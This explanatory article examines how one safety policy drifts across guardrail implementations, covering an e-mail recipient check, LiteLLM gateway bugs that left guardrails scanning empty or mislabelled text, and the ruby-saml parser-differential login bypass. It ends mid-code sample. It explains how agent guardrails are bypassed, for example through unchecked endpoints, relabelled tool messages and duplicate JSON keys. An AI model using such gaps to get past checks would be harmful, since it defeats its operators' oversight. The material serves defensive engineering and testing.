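# Keeping a safety policy consistent across many implementations and integration points

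## How one rule comes to behave differently in different places

Organisations have rules about what their software may do, such as which records a clerk may open, how large a payment may go out without a second signature, and whom an AI agent may write to. An AI agent is a language model that a program allows to call tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. A *safety policy* is a rule of this sort, stated separately from any program that enforces it. A *guardrail* is a check that allows, blocks or changes an input, output or action under such a policy while the software runs.

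One policy usually needs many guardrails. A large organisation writes its services in several programming languages, puts gateways in front of some of them and builds its agents on more than one framework. Each of these places gets its own copy of the rule or its own way of calling a shared copy. The copies start out alike and then diverge, which engineers call *drift*. The problem is much older than AI agents, but agents have made it more pressing. Microsoft describes the controls that development teams now put on agents as fragmented and inconsistent.

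### One rule, two programs

Take a simple policy: an agent may send e-mail only to addresses at example.com. One team enforces it in Python.

```python
def may_send(message):
    return message["to"].lower().endswith("example.com")
```

Another team enforces it in JavaScript, with a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of texts).

```javascript
function maySend(message) {
  return /@example\.com$/.test(message.to);
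}
```

Both functions test whether the "to" field ends with the company's domain. They agree on ordinary messages but not on unusual ones, and a reviewer could easily mistake them for equivalent.

| Recipients of the message | Python | JavaScript | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ana@example.com | allows | allows | allow |
| ana@Example.com | allows | blocks | allow |
| ana@notexample.com | allows | blocks | block |
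| ana@mail.example.com | allows | blocks | unclear |
| a list: eve@outside.test, ana@example.com | stops with an error | allows | block |
| to ana@example.com, cc eve@outside.test | allows | allows | block |

Domain names are not case-sensitive, so the JavaScript version is too strict about Example.com. The Python version is too loose about notexample.com, a different domain that anyone could own, because its author left out the @ sign. Neither program is wrong about mail.example.com until somebody decides whether "at example.com" includes subdomains. A tester needs an *oracle*, a source of the correct answer for each input, and the policy's wording is not precise enough to serve as one here.

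The list of recipients gets different results because JavaScript's test function converts its input to text before matching, according to MDN, the reference site for web developers. The two addresses become one string that ends in @example.com, so the message goes to Eve as well. If the addresses were in the opposite order, the same function would block the message. Python has no lower-case operation for lists, so the check crashes there.

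Copying the JavaScript pattern into Python fixes the notexample.com problem but introduces a new disagreement. In JavaScript's default mode, the dollar sign matches only at the end of the text. In Python, according to its documentation, it also matches just before a final newline, so an address followed by a stray newline passes in Python and fails in JavaScript. Larson (2024) describes being surprised by this in *Regex character “$” doesn't mean “end-of-string”*. *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation*, guidance from the open-source security group OpenSSF, treats the dollar sign's meaning as something to check for each language. A stray newline probably redirects no mail by itself, but the example shows that two teams can use identical patterns and enforce different rules. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021) cites earlier research which found that moving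 patterns between languages changes both their meaning and their speed, and that developers test only 17% of their regular expressions.

### Four kinds of difference

The letter-case and notexample.com rows are differences of *meaning*, because both programs read the same address but apply different rules to it.

The list and the cc field are both differences of *input*, where the check reads something different from what the component that acts reads. The JavaScript check reads a single text where the mail client reads two addresses. Both checks read only the "to" field, while the mail client also delivers to everyone in cc. An example in the Python documentation for collecting all the recipients of a message gathers four fields (to, cc, resent-to and resent-cc) but omits bcc.

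Security researchers call it a *parser differential* when two programs read different content from the same bytes. Python's e-mail module had a fault that could produce one. According to *CVE-2023-27043* in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, the module in Python versions up to 3.11.3 could pick out the wrong part of a header as the address when the header contained a special character. Some applications grant access only to people who can receive mail at a company's domain, and an attacker could get past that check because the application applied a correct rule to the wrong piece of text.

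The usual remedy is to convert the input to a *canonical form*, a single agreed representation, before any check runs. For the e-mail rule, this could be a list of every recipient from every field, with one address per entry and domains in lower case. This works only if the mail client then sends to exactly that list. If the client takes the recipients from the original message instead, the check and the action have separate inputs again.

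A cruder difference is one of *coverage*, where some route to the mail server never calls the check. A second tool may also be able to send mail, or a developer may have connected the agent directly to the server for a test and never removed the connection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the default route from a model's proposed tool call to its execution in LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used families of agent software, and in the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three rely on the developer who assembles the system to decide whether a particular call is permitted. The paper's demonstration sends an unauthorised payout through a real framework to a mock payment service. The payout goes through by default, but the system refuses the identical call once a check is added.

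The same rule can behave differently on two servers even when every copy has the same source code and every route calls it, because the servers may run different versions of the underlying software. For example, a fix to Python's e-mail module added a "strict" setting that rejects malformed addresses. The Python documentation lists this setting as the default from version 3.13, and the Python developers also added the change to 3.10.15, with an option that restores the old behaviour. Two servers can therefore run the same guardrail file, one on 3.10.14 and the other on 3.10.15, and read a malformed address differently. Two servers on the same version can also differ if only one is configured to use the old behaviour.

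### Deciding and enforcing

Engineers often separate the component that decides whether a policy allows something, the *decision point*, from the component that carries out the decision, the *enforcement point*. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) set out this division for routers that reserve network capacity, and its terms have since spread well beyond networks. The enforcement point receives an event, sends the decision point a request describing it, and accepts or refuses the event based on the answer. The two may sit on the same machine or far apart.

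The framework requires the enforcement point to contact the decision point even when a request carries no policy information. Otherwise a requester could escape control by leaving the information out, much as a message with an empty "to" field and recipients in the cc field might escape a guardrail that runs only when "to" is filled in.

*Authorization API 1.0*, edited by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale for the OpenID Foundation, is a current standard for the exchange between enforcement points and decision points. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 2026) announced in January 2026 that the foundation's members had adopted it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, with optional context, and the answer is true or false. The standard fixes the form of the request but not the policy language or the inner workings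 of the decision point, so two conforming decision points may answer the same request differently. Enforcement points can also differ, because one that receives a "true" with extra information it does not understand may either refuse the request or go ahead.

Implementations can also differ in what they do when a check returns no answer. A system *fails closed* if it blocks an action whenever it cannot complete the check, and *fails open* if it allows the action. Under the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, an error in evaluating one request counts as a refusal. An error in the whole exchange returns an HTTP error code with no decision, so the outcome depends on how the enforcement point handles that error. In the e-mail example, the Python check crashes on a list. If the crash also stops the sending code, the system fails closed, largely by luck. If a developer has wrapped the check so that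 the program logs errors and continues, the system fails open and sends the message.

The phrasing of a rule also affects whether anyone notices a mistake in it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), advised designers to state the conditions for permission rather than for refusal. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should have got through, and that person complains. If the rule instead lists who to exclude, a mistake tends to let somebody through, and nobody notices in normal use.

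The repaired Python module now returns an empty address for more malformed addresses than it did before. An empty address does not end in example.com, so the permission rule blocks it, but a rule that blocked only addresses at a competitor's domain would let it through. The tests in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* include a payment whose amount is "not a number", a special value for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. The rule "block if the amount exceeds the limit" would let this payment through, while "allow if the amount is within the limit" would stop it. The guarded system in the tests refuses the payment.

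### Checking every access

The idea that every access needs a check is one of the oldest in computer security. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's answer, a mechanism called the *reference monitor*. It compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

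These requirements conflict, as Anderson showed with the HIS 635, a mainframe of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the check did not resolve the conflict, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. The same problem arises whenever a guardrail exempts a "trusted" internal service. That service becomes part of the security mechanism, and somebody has to examine it as closely as the guardrail.

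Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement *complete mediation*, the name it still has. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since, which is a difference of version in the sense used above. Neither this principle nor their advice on shared mechanisms settles how far an organisation should centralise its checks. Complete mediation seems to favour one shared check with no copies, but they also advise keeping to a minimum any mechanism that all users share and depend on, because a fault in it harms everyone and it has to satisfy everyone.

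It is hard in practice to establish that a system checks everything. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, the core that programs cannot go around. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.) An earlier version of the paper reported that the kernel checked all 123 paths from agent to system. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked, and the author withdrew the earlier figure. The kernel checked every tool call, but the system still had six acknowledged unchecked paths among its system calls. This should be about the easiest case, since the designer was counting the paths of a system built for the purpose.

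Formal verification does not remove the difficulty either. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorisation system for agents with a formally verified core, but its guarantees depend on every relevant send passing through the check. The core cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. It also cannot detect a wrong address supplied by a compromised address directory, because it will have followed its lookup rule correctly.

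### Several paths and several checks

Some elementary set theory shows why the arrangement of the checks matters as much as their quality. Let P be the set of requests that the policy permits. An *enforcement path* is one complete route from a request to its effect, with whatever checks lie on it. Suppose there are n such paths, and they allow the sets A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. If a request can take any of them, the system as a whole allows the union:

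A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

This stays inside P only if every set does. The loosest path in effect sets the policy, and a path with no check allows everything, however good the other n − 1 checks are. A persistent agent can find such a path without being malicious, for example by trying a second mail tool after the first blocks the request.

If the request must instead pass n checks in series, it gets through only when all of them allow it. Writing A₁ to Aₙ now for the sets that the single checks allow, the system allows the intersection:

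A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

One sound check is then enough to keep the system inside P, but anything that any one check wrongly blocks stays blocked. When the Python and JavaScript versions are on separate routes, mail to notexample.com gets out through the Python service. Putting one behind the other stops that mail, but also blocks legitimate mail to ana@Example.com.

Suppose each check wrongly allows 1% of forbidden requests, and the errors are independent. Two alternative paths then let through 1.99% and ten let through about 9.6%, while two checks in series let through 0.01%. If both checks in the series instead err on the same requests, they let through the full 1%. The cc row of the table is an error of this kind.

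The intersection also assumes that each check has a veto, which is not always true. In the framework of Yavatkar and colleagues, a router may consult a local decision point first, but the remote one makes the final decision and may overrule it. Gazitt and colleagues let the enforcement point choose how to combine the answers to several questions sent together. "Deny on first deny" works like a logical *and*, and "permit on first permit" like a logical *or*. If a message has three recipients and there is one question about each, the *and* setting gives the intended rule, but the *or* setting approves the whole message as soon as one recipient is acceptable.

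### Methods for keeping copies in agreement

*Differential testing* means giving the same inputs to two or more implementations and examining every disagreement. It would flag four of the six rows in the table without anyone working out the right answers beforehand. It would miss the cc row, where both programs give the same wrong answer.

A *conformance suite* is a shared set of inputs with expected outputs that every implementation must reproduce. It can catch the cc error if someone thinks to include a cc case and its expected output.

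In *N-version programming*, teams independently build versions of a program from one specification, and the versions run together and vote on the output. The vote protects against a mistake that only one team makes, but it may select a wrong output when two or more versions fail on the same input, which is called a *coincident failure*.

*Policy as code* means writing the policy in a machine-readable language that a general-purpose engine evaluates, so that the Python and JavaScript services can both use the same text of the rule. This addresses differences in how the services interpret the rule, but each service still has to gather the right recipients, run the check on every route and load the current version of the file. Somebody also has to write the policy in the new language, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors when they must translate what they want protected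 into a very different notation.

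## LiteLLM: one guardrail applied to many API formats

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that sits between an organisation's applications and the companies whose models they use. *LiteLLM*, a guide from NeuralTrust, which sells a guardrail for the gateway, explains that an application sends all its requests to one interface modelled on OpenAI's, and the gateway routes each request to whichever provider serves the chosen model. The gateway also holds the providers' keys and tracks spending. One guardrail in the gateway should cover every application behind it, but several repairs in 2026 show why this is difficult in practice.

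An application that calls a provider directly avoids the gateway's checks, so NeuralTrust advises making the gateway the only network route out. The gateway handles the model's answer but not what an agent then does with it. Checking those actions requires hooks inside the agent framework.

### From request to answer

Suppose an organisation forbids staff to send customers' e-mail addresses to an outside model, and someone types one into a chat application. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lists the points where a check can run. In "pre_call" mode, the guardrail runs before the gateway forwards the request, so it can block the message or mask the address. In "during_call" mode, the guardrail runs alongside the model, and the gateway holds back the answer until the check finishes. This saves time but does not suit this policy, because the provider may already have the address when the guardrail detects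 it. In "post_call" mode, the guardrail checks the model's answer. In "logging_only" mode, it scans the exchange afterwards and never blocks anything.

A guardrail checks text, and each API format stores that text in a different place. OpenAI's Chat Completions format has a list of messages and puts the text in each message's content. OpenAI's Responses format has an "input" field that can hold a string or a list of items of several types. Anthropic's Messages format has a separate field for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and puts tool call results in blocks inside the user's messages.

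LiteLLM deals with this through *translation handlers*, one for each endpoint (an address where the gateway accepts a particular kind of request). According to LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints*, a handler copies every piece of text in the request into a flat list, notes where each piece came from, and passes the list to the guardrail in one call. The guardrail either blocks the request or returns the texts, some of them possibly masked, for the handler to put back in their original positions. The handler does the same with the model's answer.

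The guide's sample handler returns the request unchanged if it finds no messages, and calls the guardrail only if the list of texts isn't empty. That is reasonable for a request without text. However, a handler that reads the wrong field also produces an empty list, so the request goes through unchecked with no error.

### How the combinations multiply

With m endpoints and n guardrails, there are up to m × n combinations. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, which describes an interface for outside guardrail services, lists nine kinds of endpoint. *How to Add Guardrails to LiteLLM* (Howroyd, 2026) counts more than 40 outside guardrail providers. Even with only 40 providers, there would be up to 360 combinations.

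With translation handlers, developers write one handler per endpoint and one checking function per guardrail, which makes 49 pieces of code instead of 360. But an operator can still choose any of the 360 combinations of endpoint and guardrail, and each has to work. Each combination may also behave differently for requests and answers, and for streamed and complete answers. That makes as many as 1,440 cases, though some endpoints do not stream.

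Some guardrails attach directly to the raw request instead of using the handlers. LiteLLM names a dozen, including Aporia, Lasso, AIM and Cato Networks. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, anyone who writes such hooks must implement them for each type of call. For these guardrails, both the code and the behaviour multiply with the number of call types.

### Text that the guardrail never received

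In mid-2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed a fault on the Responses endpoint that had caused text guardrails to scan an empty payload, according to LiteLLM's *v1.91.3*, the notes for one of the two releases with the fix. Several guardrails share helper functions for extracting text, and these functions did not handle the Responses format properly. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* lists eight affected guardrails, including Lakera, Lasso, IBM's and Azure Content Safety.

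An operator would have had little sign of the problem, because the guardrail was configured and running. It found no violations because it had received nothing to check. A prohibited sentence that it blocked on the chat endpoint would have passed on the Responses endpoint. The repaired helpers read each type of text part and item in the format, including tool calls and their outputs.

LiteLLM's documentation describes at least five of the eight guardrails as attaching directly to the request. LiteLLM also has a translation handler for the Responses format, so two pieces of code extract text from the same kind of request, and one can extract it correctly while the other doesn't.

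The developers added the same fix to two release lines, in versions 1.90.4 and 1.91.3. Version 1.91.2 lacks the fix, so an operator who upgraded to it from 1.90.4 would have reintroduced the fault.

The handlers have had similar gaps. Anai-Guo (2026) reported one in June in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks*. The handler read only the key "text", which holds the text of ordinary blocks in Anthropic's format, and missed tool results, which keep theirs under "content". As a result, no guardrail on the generic interface checked files, database rows or anything else a tool returned before it reached the model.

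Anai-Guo's first fix extracted the tool results correctly but wrote the masked version back under "text", leaving the original under "content". A guardrail would have appeared to mask a password while the model still received it. An automated code reviewer noticed this, and Anai-Guo changed the handler to record the exact position of each piece. Another automated reviewer then found that the setting that excludes tool messages from scanning had no effect on these blocks.

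LiteLLM now guards against one such error on the Responses endpoint. If a guardrail returns a list of texts that does not match the list it received, LiteLLM rejects the request instead of sending it unmasked.

Since release 1.103.0, guardrails on Anthropic's endpoint also scan the system prompt. This closes a gap, but some desktop applications send a long system prompt with every request, and LiteLLM warns that a strict filter for prompt attacks can block it even when the user's own words are harmless. Operators can exclude system messages from the scan, but the setting works differently on each endpoint. On Chat Completions, it excludes every message with the system role. On Anthropic's endpoint, it excludes only the separate system field, because system entries inside the message list come from the client. On the Responses endpoint, it has no effect on most guardrails.

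### A guardrail that ran only for streamed answers

Operators can attach a guardrail to a single model. An organisation might do this to keep personal data away from a hosted model while leaving a model on its own machines unrestricted. Before the guardrail runs, LiteLLM has to copy the names of the model's guardrails into the request's metadata. A second function then looks for the guardrail's name there and skips the guardrail if the name is missing.

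In March 2026, this copying step was present in the code for streamed answers but missing from the code for complete answers, as the contributor michelligabriele (2026) found in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*. The operator would have seen the guardrail listed for the model and working on streamed answers, but on complete answers it did nothing and raised no error.

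The fix added the same copying step to the other route in five lines of code, along with ten tests. An earlier fix for the same bug report had covered only the check before the model call. LiteLLM's *v1.87.4* records a further correction that gave these guardrails a single pre-call hook.

A quick manual test could easily have missed the fault. The guardrail still ran whenever the request named it, because the name was already in the metadata. Several test commands in LiteLLM's introduction to guardrails name the guardrail this way. A tester who copied one would have seen the guardrail work but would not have tested the broken route.

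### Output labelled as input

Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers define guardrail rules and apply them to text from anywhere, including a LiteLLM gateway. The caller labels each text as input or output, and customers often set different rules for the two, such as allowing names in questions but hiding them in answers.

In April 2026, the contributor shivamrawat1 reported in *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses* that LiteLLM's function for calling Bedrock Guardrails labeled all text as input, even the model's answers. A rule that covered only output would not have applied to those answers. This fault is harder to spot than an empty payload because the operator's logs would have shown the guardrail receiving the full answer and returning a verdict. The fix sets the label according to whether the text is a prompt or an answer,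 and LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* now describes an output scan for answers.

Every word of the text was correct, but this is still a difference of input in the sense of the previous section, because a decision point also depends on the description that comes with the text. The same problem occurs elsewhere. Bedrock can check whether an answer agrees with a reference text, but by default LiteLLM sends it only the answer. Such a policy "never blocks anything", in LiteLLM's words, until the operator turns on a setting that also sends the system prompt and the question. NeuralTrust's detector for malicious instructions hidden in tool results examines only messages with the role "tool", so it checks nothing if code relabels every message as coming from the user.

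### Endpoints without translation

A pass-through endpoint forwards a request to the provider in the provider's own format. According to LiteLLM's *Why Pass-Through Endpoints?*, the gateway does no translation. Organisations choose these endpoints to move existing software behind the gateway, or to use features that only one provider offers.

According to LiteLLM's documentation, guardrails are still off by default on the pass-through endpoints that an operator sets up. *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* explains that a request skips the guardrail flow entirely if the endpoint's configuration has no guardrail section, or an empty one. An operator could easily assume otherwise, because LiteLLM's general guide describes a "default_on" setting that runs a guardrail on every request. LiteLLM's *v1.84.0* made authentication the default for pass-through endpoints in 2026, so with default settings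 the gateway authenticates callers but does not check the content of their requests.

Once the operator names at least one guardrail for the endpoint, the guardrails set for the organisation, team and key also run. Guardrails normally receive the whole request as one block of text. The operator can limit them to particular fields, but this risks repeating the mistake in the e-mail example, where both checks ignored the cc field. LiteLLM gives the example of a reranking request, which contains a query and a set of documents to sort by relevance. If the operator selects only the query, nothing checks the documents.

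LiteLLM's built-in routes to Bedrock are partly an exception. The gateway checks text and attachments on the Converse route but does not check attachments on the Invoke route.

### Checking an answer while it streams

A language model produces its answer a piece at a time. Chat applications usually display each piece as it arrives, so the user can start reading within a second or so. A guardrail that checks the whole answer has to wait for the last piece, and by then the user has read the earlier pieces.

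In LiteLLM, guardrails in "post_call" mode handle streamed answers in one of two ways by default. Built-in guardrails that use the shared checking function, such as the one for Bedrock, hold back the entire answer until it passes. A custom guardrail that uses the ordinary hook for finished answers runs after the gateway has delivered the stream, so LiteLLM calls it audit-only. An operator who replaces a built-in guardrail with a custom one may therefore go from blocking unsafe answers to only recording them, without changing the mode.

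If the answer is held back until the scan ends, the user loses the benefit of streaming and, according to LiteLLM, receives the whole response in one burst. The delay is the full generation time plus the scan, and it grows with the length of the answer.

There is a compromise, which is to scan at intervals while the text flows. If an operator turns off buffering for the Bedrock guardrail and changes nothing else, the gateway scans after every fifth piece. Each scan covers all the text so far, since a violation may depend on earlier words. An answer of N pieces with a scan every k pieces therefore sends this much text to the guardrail:

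k + 2k + 3k + … + N = N(N + k) / 2k

For 500 pieces and k = 5, the scans cover 25,250 pieces in total, about 50 times the length of the answer, and Amazon charges by the amount of text scanned. Each scan also pauses the stream unless the operator lets it continue, in which case the user sees some text before it has been checked. LiteLLM also lets a guardrail withhold a set number of characters from the end of the text, so that when a card number is split between two pieces, the first half isn't sent before the second arrives.

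Support for buffering varies by endpoint and product. The buffered mode in NeuralTrust's connector for LiteLLM works only on Chat Completions. The equivalent Bedrock policy in MuleSoft's gateway does not moderate streamed answers at all. LiteLLM's integration with Model Armor, another guardrail service, used to fail open, releasing a chat stream unscanned if it could not assemble the pieces. LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* changed the integration in September 2026 to refuse such a stream.

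### A test for every combination

One fairly simple test would have exposed all these faults. The tester invents a phrase that appears nowhere else, writes a rule that prohibits it, and sends the phrase through every combination of endpoint, guardrail and mode. A stand-in for the real guardrail service blocks the phrase and keeps a copy of everything it receives.

```python
phrase = "blue-heron-4417"
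for case in all_cases():
    stand_in.clear()
    result = send(case, phrase)
    assert result.verdict == expected[case]
    assert stand_in.received(phrase, label=case.direction)
    if expected[case] == "block":
        assert phrase not in result.shown_to_user
```

The first assertion compares the verdict with a table of expected results, which makes this a conformance suite. The table has to come from the written policy because the correct result is not always "block". For example, a logging-only guardrail should never block. Lakera's guardrail has a setting that masks personal data before the model call, but in "during_call" mode the same setting blocks the request because it is too late to mask the data.

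The second assertion proves that the guardrail received the text. It also helps explain a failure, as the table shows for a rule that should block the phrase.

| Fault | Verdict | What the stand-in recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Responses endpoint, mid-2026 | allowed | a call without the phrase |
| Guardrail set on a model, March 2026 | allowed on complete answers | no call |
| Wrong label, April 2026 | allowed if the rule covers only output | the phrase, labelled as input |
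| Pass-through endpoint with default settings | allowed | no call |

The last assertion catches a guardrail that reports a block after the user has already read the answer. To catch the masking error in Anai-Guo's first draft, the tester would also need to replace the model with a stand-in and check whether it received the masked or the original text.

LiteLLM provides much of what such a test needs. Its "mock_response" field sets the model's answer in advance, so the tester can put the phrase in the output without calling a model. Another option returns a record of the guardrails that ran, or an empty list if none did, but it does not work for streamed answers. These records cannot replace the stand-in, because a guardrail can run without scanning anything, as those on the Responses endpoint did. The settings for Aporia, Cato Networks and Lakera include the address of the guardrail service,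 so the tester can point them at the stand-in if it imitates each service's replies. A stand-in with a fixed rule also avoids the varying verdicts that guardrails can give when they are themselves models.

The test cases should vary where the phrase appears (in a user message, a system prompt, a tool call or a tool result) and how the operator switched the guardrail on, since the March fault affected only guardrails set on a model. Testing each endpoint with one guardrail would be much less work than testing every combination, but it would be enough only if every guardrail extracted text through the same code. A guardrail that used the Responses translation handler could have passed while the eight that relied on the shared helpers failed.

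LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* contains something close to one row of this matrix. It lists the fields verified on seven endpoints, with the Lakera guardrail in "pre_call" mode on release 1.110.3. It also lists what remains outside the verified coverage, including Anthropic's system field and the answers on both the Responses and Anthropic endpoints. The integration includes the Responses format's "instructions" field in what it prepares for inspection, but a request with flagged text only in that field still reached the model provider, which shows the value of running the test as well as reading the code.

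The matrix keeps changing. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) include a development release from 4 December that makes Presidio, a guardrail for personal data, scan the arguments of earlier tool calls. LiteLLM's developers are also rewriting the gateway in Rust. LiteLLM's *Rust AI Gateway* lists only two routes that the main Python gateway now serves in Rust, one for reading text from images and one for transcribing audio through Bedrock. According to LiteLLM, each route moves to Rust only after it passes parity and end-to-end tests. A parity test, like the comparison of the two e-mail checks, misses any gap that both versions share.

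## ruby-saml: two parsers reading the same login message

ruby-saml is an open-source library that lets people log in to a web application with their employer's account. In November 2024, researchers found that an attacker could use it to log in as somebody else. The library did verify the signature on the forged login message, and the signature was genuine. However, it used two parsers to read the message, and they could find different content in the same bytes. LiteLLM's gateway sometimes gave its guardrails the wrong text, whereas here the disagreement was inside a single check.

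### How a SAML login works

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is a standard for single sign-on, which lets a user log in to many applications with one account. An employer runs an *identity provider*, a server that authenticates the user and writes an *assertion* stating who the user is. The assertion is in XML, a text format of nested, labelled elements. The identity provider signs the assertion and sends it to the application through the user's browser. The user could alter it on the way, so the application must verify the signature before trusting the name inside.

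GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that the signature covers the assertion only indirectly. The identity provider hashes the assertion, producing a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. It stores this hash, called the digest, in a block named SignedInfo and signs that block. The application then checks that the assertion's hash matches the digest and that the signature is valid for SignedInfo. Together these checks connect the signature to the assertion, as long as the digest comes from the same SignedInfo block that the signature check uses.

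### What each parser read

ruby-saml used REXML, a parser written in Ruby, and Nokogiri, which wraps faster-changing outside libraries such as libxml2. GitHub's researchers think the developers added Nokogiri because REXML could not put XML into canonical form, which the library has to do before hashing. Each test took one item from each parser.

| Test | Read with Nokogiri | Read with REXML |
|---|---|---|
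| Does the digest match the assertion? | the assertion | the digest |
| Is the signature valid for SignedInfo? | SignedInfo | the signature |

This did no harm with an ordinary message, because both parsers found the same signature block. But an attacker could write a message in which each parser found a different block. The first test then compared a forged assertion with a digest that nobody had signed, and the second verified a genuine SignedInfo unrelated to that assertion. Both tests passed, and the application logged the attacker in under the forged name.

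According to GitHub, the library would have been secure against this even with two parsers if it had read the digest from the SignedInfo it had already extracted. The second parser made the attack possible, but the more basic mistake was running two checks without making sure they applied to the same thing.

The attacker needed one valid signature made with the organisation's key, which could come from an ordinary employee's login or, in some cases, from the identity provider's public metadata.

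### Discovery and repair

GitHub stopped using ruby-saml in 2014 and wrote its own SAML code. After researchers found vulnerabilities in that code, GitHub considered going back to ruby-saml and first invited selected researchers to attack a test system. One of them, known as ahacker1, and Peter Stöckli of GitHub Security Lab each noticed the two parsers while reading ruby-saml's code.

ahacker1 and Stöckli found different ways to make the parsers read the same message differently. GitHub Security Lab attributes ahacker1's flaw, CVE-2025-25291, to the handling of document type declarations, an optional part of an XML file that can define its structure. Stöckli's flaw, CVE-2025-25292, involved namespaces, which XML uses to keep element names from different vocabularies apart. Stöckli found it with the help of a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs. The security company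 PortSwigger independently found the same vulnerabilities, according to its *SAML roulette*.

GitHub was not using the library for its own logins, but its researchers found that GitLab, a rival code-hosting platform, was exploitable. The RubyGems page *ruby-saml* lists about 120 million downloads. Some applications use the library only through another package, omniauth-saml, which also needed an update.

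The fix came almost four months after the report to the maintainer. Stöckli's flaw had already bypassed the mitigations GitHub planned for the first one. An early idea was to remove one of the parsers, but that would have broken applications that relied on the library's existing interface. Instead, the maintainer, Sixto Martín, released a compatible fix on 12 March 2025 that kept both parsers. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-25291*, the new code checks document type declarations when it loads a message, specifies namespaces when it searches the message, and separates the work of the two parsers.

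### Two versions of the same fix

Martín released the fix in version 1.18.0 and, for users of an older line, in version 1.12.4. The release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, describe the security fixes in both versions in identical words. But according to the maintainers' advisory from that December, included in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), attackers could still bypass authentication in 1.12.4 through a difference in namespace handling, while version 1.18.0 was not vulnerable.

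An operator reading the release notes in March would have had little reason to prefer either version. Both included a fix, but the fixes behaved differently, unlike the LiteLLM case, where the danger was a release that lacked the fix.

A second advisory from that December concerned canonicalization, the conversion of XML to a standard form. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), libxml2 could return an empty string when it failed to convert invalid XML. ruby-saml then hashed the empty string as if the conversion had succeeded. This resembles the LiteLLM guardrails that scanned an empty payload and found no violations. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* calls this type of attack "void canonicalization". Removing REXML would not by itself have fixed the fault, because the empty string came from libxml2, which Nokogiri uses. Version 1.18.0 also fixes this fault.

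The record is therefore mixed on whether patching a differential is enough. Version 1.18.0 kept both parsers and withstood the attacks that defeated 1.12.4. Its successor, 1.18.1, still depends on both, and GitLab's *Advisories for Gem/Ruby-Saml package* listed nothing newer than the 2025 advisories in late August 2026. But such a patch deals only with the disagreements between the parsers that its author knows about or anticipates, whereas removing one parser also removes those that nobody has found yet.

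The library's history gives some reason to expect more flaws. In 2016, 2018 and 2024, it had already received fixes for flaws in how it processed signed messages. The 2024 fix added a check that only one element in a message could have a given identifier. That check was in place when ahacker1 and Stöckli found their flaws, but it did not prevent those flaws.

Keeping an old release line compatible also leaves more copies to maintain. Debian, a Linux distribution, removed ruby-saml from its development collections in April and May 2025, according to Debian's *News for package ruby-saml*, but kept issuing security updates for version 1.11.0 in an older release. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) still listed the package in Ubuntu 24.04 as needing evaluation in August 2026, eight months after the advisory.

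### Why parsers disagree

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed a line of research called language-theoretic security, or LangSec, to explain faults like these. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and the parser as the machine that checks whether a string belongs to that language.

Write P(b) for the structure that parser P builds from the bytes b, and Q(b) for the structure that parser Q builds. Let q be a query such as "find the first signature". There is a parser differential for this query if, for some b,

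q(P(b)) ≠ q(Q(b))

Proving that no such b exists is difficult. For *regular* languages, the simple kind that basic text patterns describe, an algorithm can always decide whether two descriptions define the same set of strings. No algorithm can do this for every pair of grammars that describe *context-free* languages, which allow nesting to any depth. XML allows such nesting, and real XML parsers are large programs that may not follow any written grammar exactly. Even if two parsers provably accept the same strings, they could still build different structures from one of them. Testers can search systematically for disagreements, as researchers have done with TLS certificates, but finding none does not prove that the parsers agree.

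LangSec recommends making the input language as simple as the job allows and rejecting anything outside it before the rest of the program acts on any part of the input. ruby-saml did not follow this advice. Nokogiri recorded parsing errors in a list without stopping, so ruby-saml had to check the list to detect a malformed message. GitHub found that this check would have blocked at least one working attack, although the two parsers would still have parsed input differently.

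A simpler format reduces the risk that two parsers will read the same message differently, but does not remove it. JSON, which many agents use for tool calls, is much simpler than XML, but its standard advises against repeating a name within an object without forbidding it.

```json
{"to": "eve@outside.test", "to": "ana@example.com"}
```

Python's standard parser keeps the last value, so a guardrail written in Python would read the recipient as Ana. If the mail tool's parser keeps the first value, the tool sends the message to Eve.

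### Acting on the object that the check examined

A parser differential is dangerous when a check relies on one reading and an action relies on another. This suggests that in any guardrail, the component that acts must use the exact object the check examined. The difference can be small in the code.

```python
# The check and the login read the message separately.
if signature_is_valid(message):
    log_in(find_user_name(message))

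# The login uses only what the check verified.
assertion = verified_assertion(message)  # stops with an error on failure
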